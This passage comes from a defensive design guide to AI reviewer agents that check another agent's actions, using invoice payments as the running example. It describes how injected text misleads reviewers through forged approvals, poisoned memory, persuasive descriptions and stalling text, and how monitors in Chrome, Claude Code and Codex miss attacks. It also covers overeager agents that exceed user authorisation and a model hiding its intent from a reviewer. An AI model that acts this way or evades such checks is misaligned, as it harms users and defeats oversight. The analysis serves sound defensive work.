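Retention terms can also depend on the model. OpenAI reserves the right to exclude particular models from zero retention for particular customers, after written notice. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that Anthropic required business customers to accept data retention for its most capable models until September 2026, when it dropped the requirement after they objected. Anyone who upgrades the reviewer's model should check the inventory again.

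**Using the main agent's provider** for the reviewer avoids sending data to another company, but the provider still receives a second request and may log it. Two models from one company may also share weaknesses, which would make the reviewer's check less independent.

**Running a local model** on the company's own servers leaves only the company's copies of the data, with none at an outside provider, but it can greatly reduce accuracy. Gupta and colleagues tested a very small model, with 4 billion parameters, that its developers had trained to respect privacy. It shared 76.2% of the facts it should have left out, about three times GPT-5.6 Sol's rate. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, a more reasonable size, shared 42.0%, close to Claude Fable 5.1's 40.3%, but completed 65.6% of tasks correctly, compared with Fable's 83.3%. Those tasks were much broader than checking one payment against four fields.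 A small model might handle that check well, but the company would have to test it.

**Confidential computing** runs the model in a protected part of the hardware whose memory the server's owner cannot read. The hardware also produces a signed statement of which software it is running, which the customer can check before sending any data. The model and the evidence stay the same, so accuracy doesn't change. However, this method takes work to set up, runs somewhat slower and limits the choice of models. The protection doesn't cover anything the software writes to an ordinary log or sends back in its answer.

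OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a different way to keep a provider's staff from seeing content. Automated systems look for misuse across related requests. The requests stay on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of a problem, except when images are flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. This limits who can read the data, but the customer or OpenAI has to store more of it.

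### Duties under European data protection law

Most of the information on an invoice is about companies, which the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) does not protect. But a contact person's name and phone number are personal data, and so is a sole trader's bank account number.

Article 5 requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. It also forbids keeping the data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires, and the organisation responsible must be able to show that it complies. Article 25 requires that organisation to limit, by default, how much data it collects, how far it processes the data, how long it stores it and who can access it. An exposure inventory records nearly the same things, so it is useful evidence of compliance.

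El Yagoubi and colleagues argue that unnecessary sharing between a company's own agents may break the minimisation rule even if no outsider sees the data. They also say the legal status of messages between agents is unsettled.

A model provider that handles personal data on the company's behalf is a "processor". Under Article 28, the company may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of protection. Their contract must require the processor to follow the company's documented instructions, keep the data confidential and secure, and delete or return it when the service ends. The processor must get the company's written authorisation before it brings in another processor, and must bind that processor to the same duties.

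The inventory may need to include firms that the company doesn't buy from directly. OpenAI, for example, uses sub-processors, and any outside tool that its models call has its own retention policy. The processor also depends on how the company buys the model. If it uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, the cloud provider is the processor, according to Anthropic, and the cloud provider's retention rules apply.

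The company still has these duties if it uses pseudonyms. Article 4 defines pseudonymised data as data that nobody can attribute to a particular person without additional information kept separately, and the company holds that information. Leaving a field out is simpler. The invoice reviewer can reach its verdict without the contact person's name, email address or phone number, so the company would struggle to justify sending them.

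## Tracing attacker-written text into the reviewer

Cutting the reviewer's request from twelve fields to four protects the company's data, but an outsider may still have written what is in those four. The supplier's name, the amount and the bank account can all come from the invoice. To find out what an outsider can put in front of the reviewer, a designer can draw a map:

1. On the left, write every place where an outsider can put text, such as the email, the attachment and the supplier's website.
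2. On the right, write every item in the reviewer's view.
3. Draw an arrow wherever something carries content across. Note whether it copies the content, rewrites it or reduces it to a fixed value such as "match".
4. Cross out the original document and see which arrows still reach the reviewer.
5. Draw arrows from the reviewer's verdict and explanation to everything that reads them.

Step 4 is usually disappointing, because most of the arrows survive:

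| Route | In the invoice system | Does removing the raw document close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted content | The request includes the invoice text | Yes |
| Main agent's summary | "The supplier has confirmed its new account" | No, the claim survives in new words |
| Arguments of the proposed action | Amount, account number, payment reference | No, the main agent may have copied them from the invoice |
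| Names and metadata | Sender's name, subject line, file name | Only if the designer removes them too |
| Shared memory | A note the main agent saved last month | No, the note outlasts the invoice |
| Reviewer's own look-ups | Old emails, the supplier's website | No, a look-up can bring the text back |

### How the text gets through

Quoted content is the easiest route to close, and Anthropic closes it in Claude Code by never showing the reviewer tool results. But there are good reasons to leave it open. In *Blocking at the Boundary*, a reviewer that saw what the main agent had read and done caught 86% of harmful actions and wrongly blocked 6% to 8% of the others. But the researchers assumed that nobody would attack the reviewer itself. Chang and colleagues point out that some injected instructions need translating or decoding, so a reviewer can see one and fail to recognise it even though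 the main agent understands it.

Summaries are harder to deal with, because the main agent may repeat a false claim that it has accepted as true. In one *Blocking at the Boundary* test, an agent handling refunds read a payment record containing a false note that an earlier refund had never reached the customer. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against genuine records, then issued an extra refund of $3,612.59 and listed it as a correction in its final report. Anyone reading only that report would have seen a real order and a sensible reason. Of the 479 successful attacks in the study, 87% took three or more steps, often passing through files, memory or other agents. The researchers selected these attacks because they worked, so the figure doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed.

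An attacker can also change the details of an action without changing which action is chosen. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that traces each argument of an action, such as an address, back to the text it came from. Removing this tracing raised the attack success rate in one set of tests from 3.0% to 24.5%. In the invoice system, code can require an account number to contain only digits. This keeps instructions out of the field, but the number could still be the thief's. The payment reference is free text, so it can contain both an instruction and the thief's number.

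It is easy to forget that attackers can write names and metadata, because these look like labels. According to *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), the code-review tool PR-Agent puts the contributor's title, branch name and description in the same message as the code. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) tested how much such text matters by reversing real security fixes and giving the vulnerable code to eight reviewers, with 15 kinds of misleading description. Claims that someone had already approved the change were among the most effective, and some weaker reviewers then rejected fewer than 35% of the changes. When GLM-5 approved a change because of such a claim, it rejected the identical code more than 80% of the time under other descriptions. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still rejected most changes. The cases were hard because the researchers kept only changes that had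 fooled at least one of two cheaper models.

In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of removing this text. They tried to get 33 known vulnerabilities past the reviewers of 20 software projects, and 32 got through with persuasive descriptions tailored to each change. Emptying the description restored detection in only 16 of the 32 cases. Also removing the change author's other notes and the code comments restored it in 12 more. The reviewers had accepted the remaining four without any persuasion.

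Shared memory can delay the effect of attacker-written text. Chang and colleagues describe an instruction from an untrusted source that an agent saves as a rule and later reads as trusted guidance. In the invoice system, the saved note "this supplier's account changes are pre-approved" might come from a fraudulent invoice that the company deleted months ago. The map therefore needs an arrow to each saved note from every past document that could have led to it.

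Even if the designer has closed a route for attacker-written text, the reviewer can reopen it by looking things up. In tests by Alexopoulos and colleagues, one reviewer dropped a correct objection after searching the code for a protection and finding text that the attacker had planted there. A look-up is only as reliable as its source. To check a bank account, for example, a reviewer can reasonably use the supplier register but not a website named on the invoice.

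### Effects to plan for

The obvious danger is that attacker-written text leads to a false approval, but telling the reviewer to approve may not work very well. Wang and colleagues added text to the evidence their checker had to judge, telling it to treat a malicious passage as harmless, and attacks succeeded no more often. In 264 tests by Alexopoulos and colleagues, stock claims of authority or correctness helped the attacker only once, and that success did not repeat. Plausible false explanations worked much better, so a reviewer that is good at ignoring commands can still be deceived.

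The attacker may instead want the reviewer to block something legitimate. A rival could try to make a supplier's invoices look fraudulent so that the company stops paying them. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) shows this kind of attack on checkers that read images, using slightly altered harmless pictures to set off false alarms. It also warns that frustrated users may switch the checker off, which would help the next attacker.

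A reviewer that never finishes can be just as disruptive. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, found that planted text could keep a checker reasoning far longer than usual, delaying agents by up to 148 times. When several agents shared a checker, one bad document delayed the others too. A time limit doesn't remove the problem, because when time runs out the system must either approve the attacker's action without a review or block it and stop legitimate work. For payments, blocking is the better choice, but someone should notice if one supplier's invoices keep timing out.

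Outside text can also make the reviewer misuse its tools. In *Conartist* (2026), a false report of a payment problem led an agent to open a table of secret keys while trying to verify the report. The agent was checking its own work, but a reviewer with the same access could make the same mistake. This is a reason to decide beforehand which records a check may open, and to limit the reviewer's credentials to those. It isn't a reason to avoid checking, since about 63% of the failed attacks that the researchers analysed involved agents examining instructions, risks or sources.

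Finally, the verdict or its explanation may carry the attacker's text back to the main agent. Melo and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-nano often repeated the attacker's explanation word for word when approving a change. They did not test whether another agent would act on the repeated explanation, but a main agent could easily give more weight to a sentence from its reviewer than to the same sentence in an invoice. If the main agent also saves the explanation to memory, next month's reviewer may read the attacker's claim as the company's own note.

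These effects need different measurements. A team that counts only harmful payments would not notice if the reviewer blocked half of the honest payments, or leaked secrets without approving any payment.

### When "unverified" gets lost

A summary can mislead the reviewer without any attack. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, studied what happens when a claim that nobody has checked loses its warning label. The main test used 40 requests that are fine with proper authorisation and risky without it, such as giving a contractor temporary access to company data. One version of the accompanying note was marked "unverified" and said that a planning agent asserted the action was authorised. The other just said that the action was authorised. The table shows how often some of the 11 models approved:

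| Reviewer model | Marked "unverified" | Bare claim |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.9% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.0% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% |

Marking the claim "verified" made little further difference. Llama, for instance, approved 60.9% of those requests. The models treated a bare "authorised" as though someone had checked it. Mistral and several others approved most requests even with the warning.

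Hu then measured how often ordinary processing removes the warning. Two stronger models judged that 10% to 13% of 60 summaries had lost it completely. Notes compressed for memory lost it in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model that compressed them.

In a full chain, one model summarised the claim, another compressed it for memory and a third reviewed the request. The three models tested as reviewers approved 0% to 5% of risky requests with the warning intact, and 57% to 81% after the chain. However, the warning made them more cautious about all requests without making them better at telling risky ones from safe ones. With it in place, they also rejected 47% to 100% of a separate set of safe requests, and after the chain they rejected none.

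The simple fixes were unreliable. A better summariser kept the warning's wording 98% of the time but often stated the authorisation first and moved the caveat to the end, and reviewers still approved 43% to 48% of risky requests. Telling reviewers to accept only verified claims solved the problem for two models, made it worse for a third and led Llama to reject many legitimate requests. Putting the status in a labelled data field helped with one summariser, but another preserved it only 10% of the time.

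These were mostly small, older models, and Hu wrote the requests, so the exact rates may not apply to a current reviewer. But Hu's recommendation is sensible for any model. Software should carry the status separately, attached to the claim. In the invoice system, code should send "account changed four days ago, unconfirmed" straight to the reviewer, because a summary by the main agent may leave only "account changed".

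### A bypassed review and an unsafe action

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, traced two attacks from entry to final action. In their system, a Supervisor, which was ordinary code, passed each task along in a fixed order. A Researcher fetched and summarised documents, a Validator reviewed the task, and an Executor carried it out on a test database of emails. The Researcher and the Validator both used the model Gemma 4 31B.

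The researchers ran 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, with three random seeds, giving 180 trials in each main condition. In some conditions, the Executor applied two checks before acting. It required a signed, single-use token tied to the task, which showed that the approval came from someone holding the signing key. It also independently checked whether policy allowed the action.

In the first attack, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval, and the Validator read the resulting summary. In the second, the researchers replaced the Validator with a compromised routine that approved everything and could sign valid tokens. They call this attack memory poisoning.

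| Attack and protection | Unsafe tasks that got past review | Unsafe actions executed | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged approval, no Executor checks | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval, both checks | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
| Forged approval, both checks and a filtering model | 4.2% | 0% | 7.4% |
| Compromised reviewer, no Executor checks | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Compromised reviewer, both checks | 100% | 0% | 0% |

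The forged approval never caused an unsafe action, even without the Executor's checks, but the Validator treated the forgery as so suspicious that it also blocked about half of the legitimate tasks. The Executor's checks did not cause the drop in blocked tasks from 59.3% to 49.1%, because they can only stop actions that the Validator has already approved. The Validator's behaviour varied a lot between runs, and the 95% interval around 49.1% is 28.1% to 70.0%.

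The filtering model removed claims of prior approval from the summary before the Validator read it. This cut false blocks to 7.4%, but the Validator now approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, or three of 72 trials. The policy check caught all three. Safin and colleagues think the obviously forged claims had made the Validator reject tasks indiscriminately, and that without them it judged tasks on their merits and made a few mistakes.

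Bypassed reviews and executed unsafe actions need separate counts. The compromised reviewer failed every time in both conditions, but the unsafe actions went ahead only when the Executor had no checks of its own. If the Executor did have checks, a company that logged only executed actions would see zero and might conclude that its reviewer was working.

To find out which check had stopped the actions, Safin and colleagues tested each one separately against the compromised reviewer. The policy check alone stopped every unsafe action, while the token alone stopped none, because its signature only proves who approved an action and the attacker held the signing key. Tokens might still stop an attacker without the key from forging an approval or reusing an old one, but the study didn't test that. The comparison also used only one seed.

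The researchers built in the compromise by replacing the Validator with code that never called the model. The 100% bypass rate therefore shows what happens after an attacker takes over a reviewer, but doesn't measure how likely a takeover is.

The main tests also made it hard for the policy check to fail, because it used the same safe and unsafe labels that the researchers used for scoring. They repeated the attacks with a separate hand-written list of allowed actions and again recorded no unsafe actions. But the same group wrote the list and the tasks, and the list matched the labels on all 60 tasks. With both Executor checks in place, the system did best when the compromised reviewer approved everything, since the policy check stopped every unsafe task and nothing blocked the safe ones. Real work includes cases like the unrequested subscription renewal, which pass every rule but still need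 judgement.

The study also covered only one model and one system design, and the forged approval was conspicuous. A subtler forgery might cause fewer false blocks and more false approvals. The policy check's protection doesn't depend on spotting the forgery, because the check never reads the retrieved document, so the route map has no arrow from that document to the check.

### When the same text misleads both agents

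People often estimate the benefit of a reviewer by multiplying two failure rates. That works only if the failures are independent. The general formula is:

P(harmful action) = P(text hijacks main agent) × P(reviewer misses it, given that hijack)

Suppose malicious invoices hijack the main agent 5% of the time, and the reviewer misses 10% of harmful payments. If the two failures are independent, the chance of a harmful payment is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. But if the text that hijacks the main agent also reaches the reviewer and raises its miss rate to 80%, the chance is 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%, eight times as high.

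In 1,000 attacks, the main agent would propose 50 harmful payments. An independent reviewer would stop 45 of them, but one misled by the same text would stop only 10. If the text also misled the reviewer in half of those 50 cases, the reviewer would miss 45% of the harmful payments on average, and each attack would have a 2.25% chance of causing harm.

The 80% is an illustration, and even 10% may be optimistic. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a content-safety checker, on a standard set of injection attacks. It missed 46% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless cases. With that miss rate, 2.3% of attacks would get through even if failures were independent. Llama Guard was built to recognise harmful content, not unauthorised actions, so a purpose-built reviewer should do better.

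Using a different company's model for the reviewer may help, but it doesn't make the reviewer's failures independent of the main agent's. The text that Zhou and colleagues tuned to stall one small model also stalled eight others, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The strongest reviewers that Melo and colleagues tested, though, rejected many changes that fooled weaker ones. The designer needs the reviewer's miss rate on payments proposed by a hijacked main agent, with the attacker's text arriving by every route still open on the map. The reviewer could miss 4% of those payments but only 0.5% of unrelated bad ones.

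A policy check can also fail, but the wording of an invoice doesn't make failure more likely. If a comparison with the supplier register catches 90% of the payments that get past both agents, the 4% falls to 0.4%. That calculation also assumes the failures are unrelated, so it doesn't hold if the thief has already persuaded someone in finance to change the account on file.

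## Choosing how much of the record the reviewer sees

Removing a source of attacker-written text from what the reviewer sees usually also removes some evidence. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each released an agent with a reviewer, and each handles this tradeoff differently. Google's reviewer sees very little, Anthropic's sees more, and OpenAI's sees much of the conversation.

| What the reviewer gets | User Alignment Critic (Google's Chrome) | Auto mode classifier (Anthropic's Claude Code) | Auto-review (OpenAI's Codex) |
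|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | The user's goal | User messages | User messages |
| Proposed action | Metadata about it | The full tool call | The full request |
| Earlier actions | No | Yes, except read-only look-ups | The relevant ones |
| What the tools returned | No | No | The relevant results |
| Main agent's own words | No | No | Updates it showed the user |
| Other facts | None described | Project instructions, a list of trusted systems, a few checks by ordinary code | Whatever it looks up |

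These agents browse the web and write software, but a company reviewing an agent's invoice payments faces the same choice. A reviewer like Chrome's would see the clerk's goal and the proposed payment. One like Claude Code's would also see the agent's earlier payments and replies to suppliers, but not the invoice. One like Codex's could read the invoice and open the supplier register.

### Chrome: the proposed action alone

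In Chrome, a planning model reads web pages and chooses what to click or type next. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which then checks whether that action serves the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered page content, so a malicious page cannot give it instructions directly.

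A page can still influence the critic indirectly, by hijacking the planner and changing the action it proposes. How much of the page's text reaches the critic this way depends on what counts as metadata, and Parker does not list the fields. A description such as "Click a button on this shop's site" contains almost nothing that an outsider wrote. Adding the button's label would give the critic more information, but would also expose it to text the shop wrote.

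The critic also cannot judge anything that depends on the page's contents. If the user wants a T-shirt, the critic can tell that adding an item to the basket at a clothing shop fits the request and that opening the user's bank account does not. But it may not be able to tell that the page has swapped in a more expensive shirt or added a subscription.

Chrome covers part of this gap with other controls. For each task, a separate gate, which also has no access to untrusted page content, selects the relevant websites. The full design lets the agent read some sites and act on fewer, although the first version tracked only the sites where it may do both. Ordinary code restricts model-written web addresses to known, public ones, because an invented address could carry private data to an attacker. Code also requires the user's confirmation before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive ones,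 such as banks. The agent tries to stop and ask for confirmation before making a purchase or payment or sending a message.

The critic's narrow view is reasonable in that setting because a person should see the basket before any money is spent. A designer who copied the critic without that human check would have nobody to catch what it misses. Google has kept the design. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still describes the critic as analysing only an action's metadata.

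### Claude Code: what the user asked and what the agent did

A programming agent may run hundreds of commands to satisfy one request, and a single command often makes little sense alone. If the agent writes a script and later runs it, the command to run it contains only the script's name. Anthropic's classifier therefore receives earlier tool calls as well as the current one, and can judge what the script would do.

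Many actions never reach the classifier, because Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit the project's own files without review, and applies the user's fixed permission rules first. Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) says that Claude Code removes the main agent's prose, the descriptions the agent attaches to its tool calls, and everything the tools return before the classifier reads the record.

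Removing tool results keeps out instructions injected through files and web pages. Removing the main agent's prose stops the agent from arguing for its own actions, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved one. Anthropic argues that the classifier seldom needs either. For example, if instructions in a file lead the agent to send the project's passwords to an unknown website, the classifier can see that the user never asked for this, even without seeing the file.

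The drawback is that the classifier cannot check where a detail came from. In Anthropic's example, an agent acts on "job abc123" when the user never mentioned that identifier. The agent may have found it by searching the list of running jobs, or it may have made it up. The search result would show which, but Claude Code has removed it from the record the classifier sees.

In an incident that Anthropic adapted from its internal log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Even if the classifier had seen the search result, it would have known only that the job existed, unless the list also named its owner. Anthropic blocks such an action when the user hasn't identified the target, so some legitimate actions are blocked because the classifier lacks evidence.

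Sometimes the agent can include the missing information in the action it proposes, so the reviewer doesn't need to see more of the record. For example, a command may delete whatever folder a variable points to, and the classifier cannot tell which folder that is if the variable was set outside its view. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier blocks the command, but the agent can retry it with the folder's actual path written in. An invoice system could similarly reject a proposal to pay "the latest order" and require an order number.

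When Anthropic added the agent's prose and the tool results to the record, the classifier did worse on a set of overeager actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the verdict. When Anthropic removed the user's messages and kept only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

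Anthropic gives no figures for this comparison, and its overeager set has only 52 actions. The comparison is still the most direct evidence from any of the three companies about how much of the record a reviewer should see, because the rest of the system stayed the same. It is also evidence against the common assumption that seeing more can only help a reviewer. The 52 actions came from overeager agents, so the drop in performance doesn't measure what an attacker could do with the wider view.

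### When a user message isn't from the user

The classifier relies on user messages to show what the user wants, and this can fail when one agent delegates to another. The second agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally go, so a classifier that checked only that agent would treat everything in them as authorised. Anthropic has the classifier check the task when the first agent delegates it, while the real user's messages are still in view. The classifier also reviews the second agent's work at the end, in case something that agent read has hijacked it.

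A user can also paste an email from a stranger into the conversation. Removing tool results won't remove that text, because it is part of the user's message.

Since March, Anthropic has started showing the classifier the contents of CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for a project, and has stopped showing it read-only look-ups such as file searches. Showing it CLAUDE.md helps because a team can write "never force push" (overwrite the shared history of the code) once, and both the agent and the classifier will read it. But CLAUDE.md often sits in the project folder, so an outsider whose change to it gets accepted could reach both models with the same text.

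Anthropic guards against a similar problem in the classifier's settings. The classifier takes its allow and block rules from the user's or organisation's settings and ignores any in the project's settings files. Anthropic explains that a downloaded project could otherwise supply its own permissions.

A limit that the user states in conversation can also be lost. If the user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes as long as it can read that message, but Claude Code may remove the message when it shortens a long conversation. For a limit that has to hold, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule that blocks the action before it reaches the classifier.

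These details apply to reviews that Claude Code requests itself. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now run the review as part of the main agent's model requests, and the documentation does not describe what the classifier receives in that case.

### Codex: the conversation and the evidence

Codex relies mainly on a sandbox, an environment that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. The agent works inside the sandbox without review. When it needs to do something outside, it asks for permission, and a second Codex agent called Auto-review approves or denies the request.

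*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The agent carried out 9,280 in the sandbox and asked to run the other 720 outside it. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

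OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that gets a compact transcript for each request. The transcript usually contains user messages, the updates that the main agent showed the user, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact action under review. It omits the main agent's private reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks to find missing information, though it rarely does.

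A reviewer with this view could handle "job abc123" much better. It might see the search that produced the identifier, and it could look up the owner's name if the transcript lacked it. It could also notice that an odd request followed a suspicious instruction in a file, whereas Anthropic's classifier would have to infer this from the action alone.

However, that file's text now reaches both models, so the same deception may mislead both. The reviewer can also see the main agent's account of why its action is safe. Read-only access prevents the reviewer from changing anything during a check, but it doesn't make what the reviewer reads trustworthy.

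The reviewer can also miss actions that stay inside the sandbox, because it sees them only if the transcript for a later request includes them. Shortening the transcript may remove something important. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model deliberately hiding its intentions could submit a request that looks harmless, and warn against relying on Auto-review to catch this.

OpenAI also reports that human and automated testers misled Auto-review into approving commands that the user had not approved. The company is working on those cases but does not expect a system of this kind to give firm guarantees.

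### What happens after a denial

All three systems normally let the task continue after the reviewer blocks an action. Chrome's critic gives the planner feedback so it can make a new plan, and the planner can hand control back to the user after repeated failures. Claude Code and Codex tell the main agent to look for a safer method rather than work around the block.

This limits the harm from false blocks. If a reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of legitimate actions, the rate Anthropic reported in March, and a session includes 200 such actions, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%, assuming the mistakes are independent. If a false block ended the session, the tool would abandon more than half of sessions this long, and few people would use it.

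Retries help a hijacked agent too. If a reviewer misses 5.7% of harmful actions, and the agent makes three attempts different enough for the reviewer's errors to be independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.943³, or about 16%. Real attempts are probably more alike than that, so the true figure should be lower, but it will still exceed 5.7% if later attempts ever succeed where the first failed.

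Claude Code and Codex limit the number of denials. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews of that turn. The second limit in each pair matters because an agent usually takes many harmless actions between risky ones, and in Codex an approved action resets the count of consecutive denials.

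In March, Claude Code would end a session if it reached the limit with nobody there to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it now refuses the action but lets the agent continue. The agent can then finish the rest of its work, but it can also keep trying. A company processing invoices overnight would do better to stop the agent and leave a note for a clerk.

When the reviewer denies an action in most Claude Code sessions, the agent now receives the name of the rule it broke, such as "Data Exfiltration", instead of a written explanation. OpenAI still returns the reviewer's rationale. A written reason gives an honest agent more information, but it can also carry an attacker's text back to the agent.

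Users can overrule some denials. In Codex, the user can approve one retry of a denied action. Auto-review sees the approval when it checks the retry, but may deny the action again if OpenAI's or the company's policy doesn't let users permit it. In Claude Code, the user can approve an action in conversation but has to name what makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is too vague because it doesn't identify the branch. In both cases, the reviewer still checks the action, with the approval as new evidence.

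### The error rates that developers report

Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives an error rate for Chrome's critic. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures, but they tested different things.

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to block if in doubt. The second looks again at anything the first has flagged and reasons before it decides. Anthropic's results from March 2026, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the classifier, were:

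| Test set | Cases | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The two stages receive the same material and differ only in their final instruction. The second stage removes nearly all the false blocks, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first had caught. For an overnight payment system, where a delay does little harm, a designer might prefer to use the first stage's verdicts and have a clerk sort out the false blocks in the morning.

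The 17% is the most useful figure because it comes from actions in real sessions, but it is based on about nine misses, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The 5.7% is more precise, with an interval of about 4% to 7%, but it comes from attacks that Anthropic generated, such as posting sensitive data to websites and hiding passwords in web addresses.

In most of the overeager misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but too readily concluded that the user had consented to it. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as permission for a force push. Such misses had little to do with how much of the record the classifier saw, since it had the user's exact words and misread them. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt. Adding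 tool results would not obviously help either, since they don't show what the user meant.

OpenAI's figures come from April 2026, when Auto-review ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting:

| What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox | 99.1% approved |
| All actions, including those inside the sandbox | 99.93% went ahead |
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% denied |
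| Synthetic injections that ran remote code, stole secrets or uploaded data | 99.3% denied |
| The same, plus destructive deletions and data tampering | 90.2% denied |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | At least one action denied in 96.1% of cases |

Trębacz and colleagues do not give the number of cases behind these percentages, so nobody can calculate how uncertain they are. The 99.93% mostly reflects the sandbox, where actions need no review. The 99.1% is more informative about the reviewer. OpenAI measured it against requests that users had approved, so it suggests a false block rate of up to 0.9%. Some users may have approved requests that the reviewer was right to deny.

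The drop from 99.3% to 90.2% shows how much the choice of attacks can matter. According to Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review allowed most of the extra cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and the researchers often agreed. If so, the wider test set partly measures disagreement over what counts as harmful.

OpenAI's lower miss rate on overeager actions (9.7%, against Anthropic's 17%) provides almost no evidence that seeing tool results helps, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic, Anthropic's came from real sessions, and the two companies used different models and rules.

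### The Trajectory Labs test

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the results of an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which tested Claude Code and Codex against the same attacks. The testers used 72 scenarios in which the agent read material containing an injection. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of private data. They ran each scenario ten times, for 720 attempts per setting, using the versions of both products available on July 17, 2026.

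| Main agent | Without its reviewer | With its reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average | 0% for each model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% succeeded | 5.83% succeeded |

This result is only weak evidence for leaving tool results out of the reviewer's view, because the Claude models almost never fell for the attacks even without a reviewer. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode therefore had about two attacks to stop, and a much worse reviewer might also have let none through.

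In Codex, about 137 of 720 attacks succeeded without Auto-review and 42 with it, a fall of 69%. Not all of this large drop can be attributed to the reviewer, because the setting without Auto-review was Full Access, which also removes the sandbox. Auto mode's results don't isolate the effect of its reviewer either, because a separate filter scans tool results for injections and warns the main agent about them. The test compares whole products, which differ in many ways besides how much of the record the reviewer sees.

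The attacks were reasonably fair to OpenAI. The testers tuned them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison, and withheld the scenarios from Anthropic. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum reasoning setting and the Claude models at a lower one. They also gave both products the same browser tools, but this left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review, so its current results may differ.

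Even the result of zero successful attacks needs careful interpretation, because ten attempts at one scenario are not ten independent tests. An agent that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. If the 72 scenarios are a random sample of similar attacks, zero successes is still compatible with up to about 4% of such scenarios working. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, relays a security researcher's later claim that an attack on auto mode works 80% of the time.

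A test to rank the views would use the same main agent and reviewer model throughout. The testers would collect harmful actions from a hijacked agent, along with legitimate actions that look similar, and show the reviewer each action three times: with metadata only, with user messages and tool calls, and with the tool results added. They could then compare false approvals and false blocks for each view. A designer can run a small version of this test on a company's own cases, which would be more useful than any published comparison.

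### Adding facts without adding outside text

Anthropic improved auto mode by showing the classifier selected additional information. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions. The attacks covered broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked and kept a second set secret.

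Anthropic improved the classifier mainly by giving it more context about the user's systems, including whether a code repository was public and whether the user had unsaved changes. It also gave the classifier explicit rules about which data could go where. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The secret set is the better test, since Anthropic couldn't adjust the classifier to fit it. On that set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. If the earlier version had missed 12 of every 100 attacks in the set, the improved one would catch about six of those and miss about two others, leaving roughly eight misses. So the gain seems to carry over to new attacks, though Anthropic doesn't report the size of either set or how many more legitimate actions the classifier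 blocked. Anthropic also added facts and rules at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much the facts contributed.

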